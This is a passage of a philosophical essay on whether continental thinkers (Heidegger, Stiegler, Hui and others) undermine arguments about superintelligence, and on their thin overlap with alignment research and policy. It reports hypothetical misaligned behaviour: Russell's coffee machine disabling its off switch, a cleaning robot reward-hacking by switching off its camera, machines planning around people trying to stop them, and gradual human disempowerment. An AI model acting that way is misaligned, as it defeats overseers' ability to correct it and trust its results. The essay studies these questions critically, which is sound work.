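The later history of the Rhine also poses a problem for Heidegger's view. After a fire at a chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the river in 1986, the governments along it agreed to bring back the salmon, and engineers have since built fish passes at several of its power stations. A follower of Heidegger could reply that officials now manage the salmon as one more stock, but if protecting a river and exploiting it are both enframing, calling them that explains little about either.

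### Superintelligence as perfect calculation

Dreyfus had used Heidegger's early work to argue that computers lacked practical skill. Iain Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), relies more on the later writings about technology. He finds two meanings in the phrase "the age of artificial intelligence". The obvious one refers to machines such as ChatGPT. In the other, "artificial" means fake and describes the intelligence of a whole society that is very good at finding efficient means but cannot understand its own situation well enough to choose a direction. Heidegger had already connected computers with this kind of thinking. In a passage Thomson quotes, Heidegger said that Western logic had finally turned into "logistics", an old word for formal logic, and that this had brought forth the "electronic brain".

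Heidegger's ideas and Thomson's remarks can be combined into an argument about superintelligence:

1. People under the influence of enframing treat everything as stock to use as efficiently as possible.
2. Calculative thinking serves this disposition, because it finds the best means to whatever ends people already have.
3. The usual definitions of superintelligence measure performance on tasks, so a superintelligence would calculate better than anyone ever has.
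4. Thinking also includes asking what things mean and which ends are worth having.
5. A superintelligence would therefore complete one way of seeing the world, and would not be the summit of intelligence.

The third step is doubtful. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually every domain of interest, including writing about the meaning of a river. Someone who lives beside the Rhine could ask a language model what the river means to people there and find the answer moving. If meditative thinking is whatever produces such an answer, a superintelligence would be better at that too. A Heideggerian could reply that the answer does not matter, because people meditate on their own lives and cannot have this done for them. The conclusion then holds, but only if one also accepts the no-mind claim that a machine has no life of its own to think about.

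The argument is compatible with the machine being possible, since Heidegger feared calculation because it works. It isn't reassuring either. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which treats people only as a threat and a stock of physical resources, is an almost perfect example of enframing. A follower of Heidegger would see in it both the badly chosen goal that alignment researchers see and a caricature of the society that imagined it.

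Thomson wonders what could lead an AI system that cares about nothing to invent new ends. But he finds it more plausible that one could invent surprising means to the ends it already has, and that ability is enough for Russell's coffee machine to disable its off switch. He also says the singularity is inevitable only if human consciousness is a product of the number and speed of connections in the brain. Good does not assume this in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

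Thomson's most distinctive objection is to a common remedy, which Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher proposed in *The Age of AI*, that people must shape the future with their values. Thomson thinks this repeats the original mistake, because it treats the future as material on which people can impose a plan. He is right that nobody has ever controlled technology to that extent. But he too wants a "more meaningful" future, and preferring one future to another relies on values of some kind.

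### No excuse for doing nothing

In 1951, when Heidegger returned to the classroom after six years, he told his students that people had perhaps for centuries "acted too much and thought too little". Thomson denies that this excuses anyone from dealing with urgent problems, though readers often take Heidegger to be recommending resignation. Thomson argues that the demand for an immediate fix comes from the same outlook as the problems, so each fix leaves the outlook in place and similar problems return. He compares the alarm over nuclear weapons with the alarm over AI. He says that technologists have adopted the rule "You must because you can!", which reverses Kant's principle that if duty requires something of you, you can do it.

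Global warming fits his account less well. Thomson himself says that people have long understood the basic steps they need to take, so the problem seems to be a lack of action. He adds that most people's understanding of the ecological crisis has little effect because it is still superficial. That may be true, but the treaty that protected the ozone layer worked without any change in how governments understood nature. A treaty on superintelligence might likewise prevent a disaster without changing enframing.

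### Tools, records and the human mind

Stiegler rejected the usual contrast between human and artificial intelligence. In a lecture in Shanghai, Stiegler (2018) began from the premise that "all noetic intelligence is artificial", where "noetic" means capable of thinking as humans do. Animals depend mostly on the organs of their bodies, but people also have organs outside the body, an idea he took from the biologist Alfred Lotka. The earliest were stone tools, made about three million years ago, and later ones include cave paintings, writing and libraries.

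Records were especially important to Stiegler because they let people inherit experiences they never had. A doctor, for example, can recognise a disease from a description written a century ago. McLuhan called technologies extensions of human faculties, but Stiegler went further and held that the faculties themselves developed through tools and records. If he was right, there was never a purely natural human mind for a machine to imitate or replace.

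Stiegler therefore found nothing strange in a machine that outdoes people. He asked why anyone would have bothered to make a bow and arrow, or a car, if it were no quicker than a person. He also quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who attacked Bostrom for putting all intelligence on a single line that runs from small animals up to geniuses. Kelly's counterexample was the squirrel, which can remember where it left several thousand acorns, as no person could. Stiegler thought that Kelly had overlooked the part that tools and records play in human intelligence, but he shared Kelly's dislike of the single line, as does Thomson. Their criticism of the line is fair, but it is a weak argument against superintelligence, because a machine could still surpass people in every kind of intelligence.

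### What people may forget

Stiegler worried that automation would destroy knowledge. He called tools *pharmaka*, from the Greek word for both medicine and poison, because a tool that supports people's knowledge can also replace it. He called the harmful outcome artificial stupidity. One of his examples was a program from a Paris music institute whose version of the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* had every note exactly right but was unbearable to listen to.

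Stiegler also discussed how internet platforms collect the traces that people leave and use them to steer behaviour. He compared these traces to the chemical signals of ants. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), had warned in 1948 that the field could lead to a "fascist ant-state". Stiegler thought that people risked living in one if they gave up their knowledge.

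Later research supports a more modest version of this worry. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils and gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those pupils scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without access, but 17% lower in an exam where no one could use it. A version designed to give hints rather than answers raised practice scores even more and largely prevented the drop in exam scores. This fits Stiegler's view that the same technology can work as a medicine or a poison.

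People may not notice what they are losing. Thomson asked GPT-4 to outline a dystopia about AI and genetic engineering, and thought the result might be a decent start for a screenplay. A Hollywood writer he consulted found it full of clichés and close to plagiarism. When Thomson asked about subjects he knew well, he could see the errors himself. Today's models make fewer such errors, so people have less reason to learn a subject well enough to find the ones that remain.

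Stiegler also claimed, more boldly, that only knowledge can produce a beneficial new departure and that such departures exceed all calculation. This is hard to reconcile with the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which uses a completely new construction. His defenders could say that a proof changes nothing until people take it up. That reply fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis better, because nobody can follow that proof, and mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true without having learned why.

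Some skills, such as shoeing a horse, can be lost without harm because most people do not need them. Applying Stiegler's warning to superintelligence would therefore require specifying which knowledge people must keep. The obvious candidate is whatever they would need to check a machine's work and notice when it was going wrong. If people lost that knowledge, a machine with a mistaken goal would be harder to stop. Stiegler said little about that possibility because he was concerned with what people do to themselves through their tools. His argument does not address hostile machines, so it does not show that nobody could build one.

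He did not want people to give up algorithms. When he gave the lecture, he was helping to develop a programme in the northern suburbs of Paris meant to use automation to support shared knowledge.

### Machines that use their own mistakes

Hui, who wrote his doctorate under Stiegler, thinks much philosophical criticism of AI is about an outdated kind of machine. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) gives the example of the "Chinese Room", the thought experiment Searle used to argue that programs understand nothing. Searle imagined himself in a room, with people outside passing him questions in Chinese, which he does not know. By following instructions in English, he hands back answers that a Chinese speaker might have written, but he understands none of them.

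Hui objects that this picture treats a computer like a mechanical watch, in which each part pushes the next and the failure of one gear stops everything. Since the 1940s, engineers have built machines that use feedback. Hui calls this recursion, meaning that the machine uses the results of its own operation to change how it operates. For example, a neural network being trained to predict the next word measures its error and adjusts itself before predicting again. Hui regards this as a basic form of reflection, a term people usually apply only to humans.

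Hui had made a related point in a 2019 e-flux interview, *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*. He said that an accident can wreck a mechanical system, but an organism can absorb accidents and make them valuable, and "so can today's machine learning". Jaeger could hardly accept this, because he thinks an algorithm remains inside a world its makers have defined. Later developments fit Hui's view better, since AI agents now cope with web pages and software faults that nobody prepared them for.

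Hui's argument works less well against Searle. The man in the Chinese room could also carry out the feedback, by changing numbers in his instructions after every mistake, and he would still know no Chinese. Hui also mentions a result from the 1930s that the "recursive functions" of mathematics are exactly the functions that a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can compute. But this result applies to programs that never learn as well as to those that do. Recursion helps to explain what machines can do, but it does not settle whether they understand what they are doing.

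Hui wrote that the machine's reflection is purely formal and cannot yet deal with content, which it would have to do before machines could approach the singularity. Until then, he argued, the singularity was a myth, and a harmful one when presented as the near future. He did not explain what dealing with content would involve. Coding agents that test and repair their own programs already go partly beyond purely formal reflection.

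Hui continues this line of thought in his new book, *Kant Machine*. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), he rejects the assumption that larger datasets will automatically produce machines that know more, and cites Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, who remembers everything. Funes can hardly think, because thinking requires him to leave details out. The comparison suits a database better than a language model, which has far too little room to store all the text it learned from, so training forces it to generalise.

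### A contest that leads to the end of history

Hui thinks that seeing AI as a rival to human beings prevents many people from understanding it. He explains their fear of AI using the work of Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher who wrote about machines in the 1950s. People were glad when horses and steam engines took over heavy work, since they still saw themselves as directing it. The workshop depended on the artisan's own body and skill, but once machines organise the information as well, people are no longer at the centre of production. Those who still believe they are will feel threatened by each new machine.

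The fear may have older roots. In *The Thinking Machine*, a response to Hui, Lee (2026) recalls that Descartes described animals and bodily functions as automata and reserved thought for the immaterial mind. When an automaton writes a good essay, it threatens a distinction between people and machines that matters greatly to anyone who still holds this view.

In Hui's account, companies then keep the contest going by announcing that a machine will eliminate a particular job. People prepare for it, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. He compares this to an alcoholic who takes each drink as a reason for the next. Meanwhile, few people notice the low-paid workers in developing countries who tell the machines which answers are correct.

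Definitions of superintelligence set the terms of such a contest when they require a machine to outperform every human specialist. That is a rather odd goal for engineers, because beating people at something is different from helping them with it. The comparison may still describe something real, though. If the fishing village takes the port authority to court, the villagers will want to know whether the port's system can outwit their lawyer.

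Hui criticizes both people who look forward to the singularity and people who dread it for expecting history to end. He starts from the philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued in 1949 that modern ideas of progress were a secular form of eschatology, the religious doctrine of the last days. He also draws on Hans Blumenberg, who replied that the modern age contained something new that could not be reduced to theology. Hui thinks that talk of the end similarly hides what is new about AI. He uses the comparison with religion better than Logan does in his remarks about Kurzweil, because Hui does not assume that a belief must be false if it resembles a religious one.

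Thomson comes closer to that mistake. He describes OpenAI's mission as a displaced religious urge, and compares the fear of AI with the panic over the millennium bug, which many people expected to cause a collapse when computer clocks reached 2000. The date passed quietly, partly because programmers had spent years repairing the software.

Hui proposes that people pause treating machines as imitation humans, rather than pause AI development. He wants people to use machines as prostheses that help them realise their own potential, and he wants different societies to develop different technologies suited to how they live. He also notes that people once feared trains, cars and aeroplanes, and that few now expect these to slip out of control. This comparison is the weakest part of the essay, because cars do not make plans and the people who worry most about superintelligence worry because it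 would make them.

### What would be left to learn

Hui (2026), in *The University Within the Limits of Automated Knowledge*, accepts much more of what AI companies predict. He expects generative AI to produce more knowledge than people can before long. If machines take over the production of knowledge, he thinks people shouldn't compete with them, just as they shouldn't try to outrun a speeding car. Knowledge of how to live well, and how to live well together, would remain. He believes the opposite of life is the loss of meaning, rather than death.

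Hui develops this through Kant's *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), which defended a university's philosophers against its theologians, lawyers and doctors. Kant joked that the public wanted magic from those professions: scoundrels wanted a last-minute ticket to heaven, and people who had ruined their health wanted a long life. Hui hears the same appeal in promises that AI will let students skip classes and graduate with honours, or let people live forever without exercise. He accepts that AI will inevitably change universities, but he thinks their main purpose is to give people a place to argue about knowledge and reason, and that economic growth should come second.

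Hui's essay imagines that machines could do university research and much of the teaching, and asks what people would still have reason to learn. Better machines would make that question more pressing. The editors who published the essay made it sound like a claim about what machines cannot do. e-flux's *Issue 161* (2026) says that, for Hui, "the impossibility of fully automating university education" marks the absolute limit of rule by AI.

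Hui's answer depends on a division that is too neat. He says that knowledge machines produced without us would have nothing to do with us. But if an AI system discovered a drug that worked against a patient's cancer, that knowledge would matter to the patient. Machines can also give advice about living well, and people often rate it highly, but advice is only part of what Hui has in mind. Students who argue about justice for three years may become fairer by doing so, and no one else can do that for them.

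### Bratton and Negarestani against the human standard

In the same essay, Hui warns other philosophers about the decades many of them spent trying to remove human beings from the centre of thought. He says this left an empty space, which two groups quickly occupied: transhumanists, who see humanity as something to overcome, and people who believe that a human being is just another computer. He thinks both groups secretly share the old human wish for control. The warning would not persuade two philosophers from his own tradition who see more promise in artificial minds.

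In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani draws on Hegel to defend the idea of artificial general intelligence. He holds that a mind is defined by what it does, so it could be made of something other than living tissue. Besides solving problems, it must use language, exchange reasons with others, and change its conception of itself in response. People learn to do this from one another, and Negarestani thinks an artificial mind would also have to learn it in a community. He opposes both those who tie thought to human biology and those who imagine a superintelligence so alien that nobody could reason with it.

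This idea of what a machine could become allows much more than Heidegger's contrast between calculating and meditating, but it doesn't show that every powerful machine would be like that. Häggström's paperclip maker could keep asking for reasons and judge each one by how many paperclips it led to. Negarestani could deny that such a machine had general intelligence, as Müller and Cannon would, but that wouldn't make the machine any less harmful.

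Benjamin Bratton, an American theorist of computation, opposes Heidegger in *After Alignment*, a talk published by Antikythera, the research programme he directs. Heidegger regretted that technology estranges people from the world they know, but Bratton welcomes this estrangement because he thinks people learn from it where and what they are. Telescopes helped show that the earth is not the centre of the universe, and scientists understand climate change largely through computer simulations. He expects AI to reveal equally uncomfortable facts about human beings.

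In his talk for Antikythera, Bratton argues that AI should not be judged by how closely it resembles people. He observes that some critics complain that AI reflects human biases, while others fear it departs from human values. He proposes that alignment should go in both directions, so that AI adapts to what cultures have learned and cultures adapt to what AI reveals. He accepts that getting machines to do what people intend is useful, and says concern about existential risk may be very sensible. But he doubts that obedience to people is a good enough purpose for machine intelligence in the long run.

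Bratton calls it "epistemic overhang" when AI discovers things that human science struggles to absorb. An unreadable AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an example. On Stiegler's view, the proof would be a record cut off from anyone's knowledge, but Bratton would see it as a chance to learn. Which of them is right may depend on whether mathematicians eventually get an explanation they can follow.

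Bratton's proposal works better for facts than for aims. After Copernicus, people had to change their minds about where the earth was, but they could not learn from astronomy how to treat their neighbours. Similarly, even if an AI system found that the port would move twice as much cargo without the village, nobody would have to conclude that the village should go. Bratton wants machine intelligence to serve "viable planetary futures". A planet without people might be viable, so if he means a future that includes them, he still needs a human standard.

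### Could it be the right aim in another society?

Heidegger, Stiegler and Hui all recommend a better relation to technology, not simply less of it, so their case against superintelligence is conditional. If a society could use an extremely capable machine without letting it determine what people learn or notice, it is hard to see why building it would be wrong on their own terms. Their objection is to building it now, in societies that already mistake efficiency for a purpose and would use the machine to become more efficient.

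That objection is serious, and it would apply even if the machine worked perfectly. But such a machine might also prevent a great deal of illness and poverty. Heidegger, Stiegler and Hui do not weigh these benefits against the loss of knowledge or meaning. Without that comparison, their argument is a reason for caution but does not prove that superintelligence is the wrong aim.

Anyone deriving the impossibility claim from this tradition would have to name a task that calculation can never do, and mathematical discovery no longer looks like a good candidate. For the no-threat claim, they would have to show that a machine confined to calculation could not plan around the people trying to stop it. Heidegger is an unlikely source for such an argument, because he thought calculative thinking would eventually treat people as one more thing to plan for.

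## How far alignment researchers have taken up these ideas

Few alignment researchers start from Heidegger or the biology of living cells. A small number have borrowed from enactivism or a similar theory in neuroscience, mostly to think about how machines might be made safe or become dangerous rather than to argue that superintelligence is impossible.

### Making the same things matter

Cannon, who with Müller questioned the usual argument for existential risk, has also proposed an enactive approach to alignment. He starts with the example of a machine that solves climate change by getting rid of people, and says it has failed to see what is relevant. He thinks most alignment researchers try to prevent this by specifying the goal better. He includes Russell, who wants a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out unsure what they are, and learns about them from how people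 behave. Such a machine would ask permission and let people switch it off. Cannon objects that this caution does not guarantee that the machine will ever understand what people want.

His alternative is to change what kind of thing the machine is:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. Beings of a similar kind will therefore share values.
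4. So an AI system will share human values if it is similar enough to people.

The similarity he means consists of having a body, physical and social surroundings, tools that extend what the body can do, and a precarious life that the system has to keep going. If the port authority's system had a home it could lose, it might treat the fishing village as more than an obstacle.

Cannon admits that this guarantees nothing, since people are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. The third step has a further weakness, because similarity might help a machine understand people without making it kind to them. Two hungry people who both want the last loaf of bread share a value, and it makes them rivals. A machine that had to keep itself alive would likewise need energy and materials for its own survival, whereas Bostrom's pi machine would seek them only as a means to another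 goal.

Cannon says the proposal may also involve a trade-off between alignment and the advantages of a different kind of mind. People want AI partly because it never tires and may find solutions that nobody would think of. A system loses more of these advantages as it becomes more like a person, so a company that built such a system would probably fall behind one that built a tireless machine. Some advantages could remain. The copy of von Neumann that Byrnes imagined would resemble a person and still think a hundred times faster, but nobody could assume it was safe.

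Cannon thinks the trade-off may apply only to his own approach, and values it mainly because it makes people ask what they want AI for. The idea has had little visible influence. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on evaluating generative AI, refers to an attempt to make AI "ontologically more similar to humans" as an initial step towards using enactivism in alignment. The description fits Cannon's paper.

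### Predicting a cup of tea

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference has attracted more interest. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or move the body to make it come true. In Filan's podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads an alignment research group at Charles University in Prague, gave the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. Their hand is empty, so they can either drop the expectation or pick up the cup.

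A creature that cared only about accurate predictions might stay somewhere nothing surprising happens. Friston answers that evolution has fixed some predictions so that experience cannot change them. If the brain always predicts a body temperature of 37°C and the body cools to 36°C, the error will disappear only when the person warms up. People then learn more specific expectations, such as that they will wear a jacket in cold weather, and these work as goals.

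Active inference resembles enactivism because it treats perception and action as a single loop in which goals begin with keeping a body within its limits. Some enactivists welcome it as a more exact version of their own view, while others object that it brings back the inner model of the world that enactivists had rejected. An alignment researcher who adopts active inference has therefore taken up only part of enactivism.

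Kulveit uses active inference to question the usual account of an agent, in which beliefs should change to fit the world and desires lead the agent to change the world. Active inference treats both as predictions. Filan objected that they must still differ, because someone who expects to hold a cup should not be satisfied with a picture of their hand holding it. Kulveit placed the difference at the edge of the body, where muscles can change things and the eye's light receptors cannot. He thinks the theory also explains why people often confuse what they hope for with what they expect.

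He regards the theory as unfinished, comparing it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and suspects that Friston's attempt to cover all living things is too ambitious. Byrnes is more critical and has argued on LessWrong that the principle behind the theory is true by definition and explains little.

#### What happens when a language model can act

In a 2023 paper, Kulveit and two colleagues compared language models with the creatures that active inference describes. The models lack a fast loop between action and perception. During initial training, a model receives text but does nothing that changes what it receives next. Its answers later affect the world, but these effects feed back into training slowly, when new models learn from text about older ones.

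Kulveit concludes from this that pure prediction is an unstable state and that a model will behave more like an agent as the loop gets tighter, whereas an enactivist could easily conclude that a language model is not an agent and poses no threat. He also expects the model to form a better picture of itself. Similarly, someone who could see a building only through hundreds of security cameras might not know which figure on the screens was them, but could quickly find out by waving a hand.

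Filan pointed out that a model already reads each word it has just produced, which looks like a closed loop. Kulveit agreed but said the loop lasts only as long as the conversation and does not change what the model has learned. Since that interview, developers have trained models extensively on the results of the models' own actions, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. The change Kulveit warned about is well under way, and agents that work on a task for a day fit his prediction better than they fit the no-threat claim.

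#### Does caring depend on the hardware?

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer 2025) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same family of theories. Kiefer argues that living things have motives because they use random fluctuations in their own bodies to produce action. A digital chip works only if it suppresses such fluctuations, so that every 0 stays a 0. A program running on the chip could follow Friston's equations exactly and still have no motives.

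Kiefer thinks this lack of motivation makes such systems less likely to become successful schemers. He also thinks it explains reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. But people do something similar when they take drugs, so reward hacking does not distinguish lifeless systems from living ones. The robot would also have found a way round its designers without wanting anything, which is the kind of behaviour that worries alignment researchers.

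Kiefer sees a trade-off like Cannon's. Real motivation would require hardware that could not be separated from the program running on it, so nobody could easily copy the system or pool what many copies had learned. Kiefer accepts that machines with real motives might be self-interested, but he prefers that problem because he thinks it makes sense to instil values only in something that can value things.

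### The AI methods closest to enactive ideas

Rafiee and Sutton, whose paper appeared in May 2026, want AI researchers to take up four enactive ideas: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment. On autonomy, they ask whether a system can judge its own behaviour and where the standard for judging it comes from. Their answers put current methods in a rough order:

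| Method | Feedback the system gets | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | None, unless someone supplies the right answer | The people who label the data |
| Planning | Whether the final conditions hold, usually yes or no | The designers |
| Control, as in a thermostat | How far the present state is from a target | The designers |
| Reinforcement learning | How much reward a whole course of action led to | The designers, through the reward |
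| Intrinsic motivation | How much better the system is getting at predicting or controlling things | Partly the system's own progress |

Among widely used methods, reinforcement learning comes closest to enactivism, because the system gathers its own data by acting and can learn from much later results that a step was good. Rafiee and Sutton also see enactive elements in active inference and in programs that learn which actions a situation allows. None of these systems is autonomous in the full enactive sense, because its standards do not come from a need to maintain itself.

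Alignment researchers have asked, but not answered, whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its skills, and whether a program with software tools counts as having a body. Without answers, engineers cannot test whether more enactive systems work better.

Their aim is more capable AI, and the paper does not discuss whether it would be safer. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) has the same aim and also leaves out safety. It draws on interoception, the body's sense of its own internal state, for ways to make AI more flexible. If engineers built machines with standards of their own, alignment would be harder, because changing the reward would no longer be enough to change what the machines pursued.

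### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit also thinks researchers lack a good theory of agents that contain other agents, as a company contains its employees. Game theory describes dealings between equals, such as two companies, but is less useful for explaining what is wrong with a cult. The members may want exactly what the cult wants, so nothing is wrong if we judge only by whether people get what they want. Kulveit would like mathematics that could describe how the cult gains power to act while its members lose it. He told Filan that companies and states might do something similar to everyone if they moved their thinking from human brains to AI.

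Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this worry into an argument:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
2. AI could do most of that work more cheaply, and competition would push companies and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer needed people would have less reason to serve them, and people would have less power to object.
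4. Trouble in one system would spread, since rich companies can influence laws and public opinion.
5. People could permanently lose control of their future, and perhaps the means to survive, without any AI system planning it.

A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would resemble one funded by oil, and could ignore its citizens. When Filan mentioned Norway, which is rich in oil and democratic, Kulveit replied that countries with good institutions before the oil arrived may do better. This is somewhat reassuring, since many countries will have such institutions when AI arrives, but AI, unlike oil, could replace the workers who run them.

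Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show how much the US economy depends on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, and labour's share of output stayed at around 60% for over a century. A large and lasting fall in labour's share caused by AI would support the second step of their argument.

#### A borrowed idea or a new one?

The argument resembles Ellul's point about falling behind and Simondon's point, which Hui takes up, about people losing their central place in production. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described how people adjust their aims to suit the technical means they already have.

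The bibliography of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that Kulveit and colleagues reached the idea largely independently. It does not list Ellul, Winner, Postman, Heidegger, Stiegler or Hui. The paper cites McLuhan once, alongside a history of printing, to support the remark that the printing press changed how culture spreads. Most of the other works it cites come from economics, political science, the study of cultural evolution and earlier writing on AI risk. The closest link to the older tradition is an article on technological determinism by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance. That article contributes to a debate Ellul helped to start, so some of the older idea may have reached the paper indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a recent article on competition between states, which makes a claim similar to Ellul's, that "what is effective becomes mandatory".

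In the 1950s, when people still did nearly all the work, Ellul already thought that no one could direct technique. Kulveit and colleagues go beyond the older writers by arguing that institutions' dependence on people has limited the damage until now, because even a brutal state needs soldiers and taxpayers. Their version is easier to test than Ellul's, since researchers can measure how much institutions still rely on people.

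Ellul's readers often complained that he made technology sound unstoppable, and this scenario has drawn a similar objection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and similar scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene, for instance by taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

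### Who cites whom

A brief search of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and arXiv in late 2026 found no alignment paper that discussed Stiegler, Hui or McLuhan at length, though it could easily have missed blog posts, comments and books. Dreyfus and Varela appear more often, but mainly in papers on AI design, such as Rafiee and Sutton's. Direct exchanges are rare. They include Baum's reply to Logan, the LessWrong discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, and Demski's essay on Sahil's ideas. There have also been isolated experiments, such as the 2018 attempt by Gordon Worley, a regular LessWrong contributor, to restate the alignment problem in terms he took from Husserl.

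Some people in AI alignment think the field is bad at absorbing knowledge from elsewhere. They blame its small size, the influence of its founders and the kind of writing that online forums reward.

The critics cite alignment researchers just as rarely. Jaeger dismisses the prospect of an AI system that escapes control, but his paper cites nothing by Bostrom, Russell or Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. When he mentions the problem of alignment, he refers readers to a book on digital humanism. The notes to Hui's 2023 essay on ChatGPT cite no work on alignment. The search did not cover Thompson's bibliographies, so he may be an exception.

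Hui has since written about alignment in *Kant Machine*, where, according to Lee, he argues that it cannot be a neutral way of encoding values that everyone shares. Kulveit raised a similar concern when he told Filan that a system with fifteen conflicting desires to satisfy might combine them in a way nobody wanted, and that its behaviour would still count as aligned with something. Hui treats such conflicts as a question for philosophy and politics, while Kulveit hopes for a mathematical theory of how to resolve them.

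Other continental writers have begun to discuss alignment. *ChatGPT: Towards an AI Subjectivity* draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how institutions shape people through discipline. The essay describes alignment as the formation of an ethical subject under discipline, and argues that current systems cannot reflect on and shape themselves as such a subject would.

A chapter on AI ethics and the Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan, published by Urbanomic, traces Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to Norbert Wiener. Wiener liked a horror story in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He warned that a machine built to win would likewise pursue victory and ignore everything else. Russell, Stiegler and Hui also draw on Wiener.

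Despite this shared source, the two sides rarely address each other's arguments. Jaeger's paper came out four years after Russell's coffee example but does not answer it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend new regulations and better forecasting tools without considering Ellul's warning that each technical remedy tends to create a need for another.

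## Influence on policy and public debate

Alignment researchers and their critics seldom read one another, but legislators and bishops can borrow from either side. It is easy to overestimate this borrowing, because the belief that machines do not really think is much older than enactivism, and an official can hold it without having read Dreyfus. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

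The critics have had almost no traceable effect on legislation, judging by which public documents cite them or were written with their help. Such links are good evidence of influence, although a citation may concern a side issue. A similar argument alone is weaker evidence, because a document's writers may have found it elsewhere. The clearest evidence of influence is a Vatican document that cites several phenomenologists but nobody who wrote against superintelligence.

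### Did Dreyfus cost AI its funding?

Dreyfus is the obvious candidate for an early influence on policy. He complained about wasted public money in his 1965 report for an organisation that advised the US Air Force, and within ten years governments had cut their spending on AI. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and federal support for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a very critical report on AI, and British funding shrank. The US defence research agency ARPA cut its AI spending in the mid-1970s.

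The details do not suggest that Dreyfus caused the funding cuts. The translation committee had started work in 1964, the year before his report, and made its own comparisons of cost and quality. RAND issued his report in a series for its staff's personal views, not as official advice. For years afterwards, ARPA kept funding the laboratories he had attacked. Historians usually attribute its later cuts to disappointing projects and a 1969 law that limited defence money to research with a direct military use. Lighthill's main technical complaint was that the possibilities a program must search multiply too fast. This resembles Dreyfus's point about the gambler who cannot examine every fact about a horse, but AI researchers already knew the problem well.

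Dreyfus had more effect on individual researchers. Terry Winograd, who wrote one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s, came to accept much of his criticism and later taught Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford.

### Embodied reason in Berlin and Rome

The German Ethics Council, which advises the country's parliament and government, published an opinion on humans and machines in March 2023. The Council tied human reason to the living body and to life with other people. It concluded that AI systems lack reason in this sense and cannot take responsibility for anything. It judged uses of AI in medicine, schools, public debate and government offices by whether they widen or narrow what people can do. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a vice-chair of the Council who contributed to the opinion, had already argued in a book on digital humanism against treating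 machines as minds. However, he trained in analytic philosophy and belongs to none of the three traditions.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is more closely connected to these arguments. Two church departments wrote this note on AI and human intelligence, and Pope Francis approved it. It makes the no-mind claim that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence develops through living in a body, and that people can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in ways that no device working only with data could match. It allows that a future AGI might appear truly intelligent, but holds that such a system would still be merely functional.

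Some of the note's philosophy comes from the continental tradition. Its footnotes cite Edith Stein, who preceded Heidegger as Husserl's assistant, for the view that empathy means grasping another person's experience while remaining aware that it is not one's own. The note says AI can only simulate empathy. It also cites Hannah Arendt, a student of Heidegger's, who feared that people would become slaves of their own know-how if knowledge and thought became separated. Heidegger is named only in a footnote about language, though another footnote describes what machines do as "calculative thinking", a phrase closely associated with him. The note does not mention Dreyfus, Varela, Thompson, McLuhan or Postman.

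The writers base their account of the body mainly on Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who taught that body and soul form a single nature and that people normally come to know things through the body. Enactivists would agree about the body but not the soul. They explain the mind by the way an organism keeps itself going, so in their view a laboratory that made an artificial organism might have made something with a mind. In Catholic teaching, the intellect belongs to a soul that transcends matter, and it is hard to see how a laboratory could supply one.

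The note also warns against what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the assumption that technology alone can solve every problem, which often puts efficiency before dignity. The idea is close to Heidegger's enframing, but Francis had developed it in an earlier encyclical by drawing on Romano Guardini, a Catholic philosopher of Heidegger's generation.

The Vatican does not conclude from this that AI poses no threat. The writers say that AI systems pursue goals people have assigned to them, but that people may lose control as the systems learn more independently. They think the possibility of an existential risk "demands serious attention", although they are more worried about malicious people misusing the technology. They therefore hold both that a machine has no purposes of its own and that it might endanger humanity, two views that would be incompatible under Jaeger's argument.

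The public heard more about regulation than about the philosophy. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, observed that news coverage around the world had concentrated on the text's call for ethical oversight and regulation, though much of the text is about human nature. However, *AI* (Tornielli, 2025), a commentary in the Vatican's newspaper, began by complaining that the name "artificial intelligence" is misleading.

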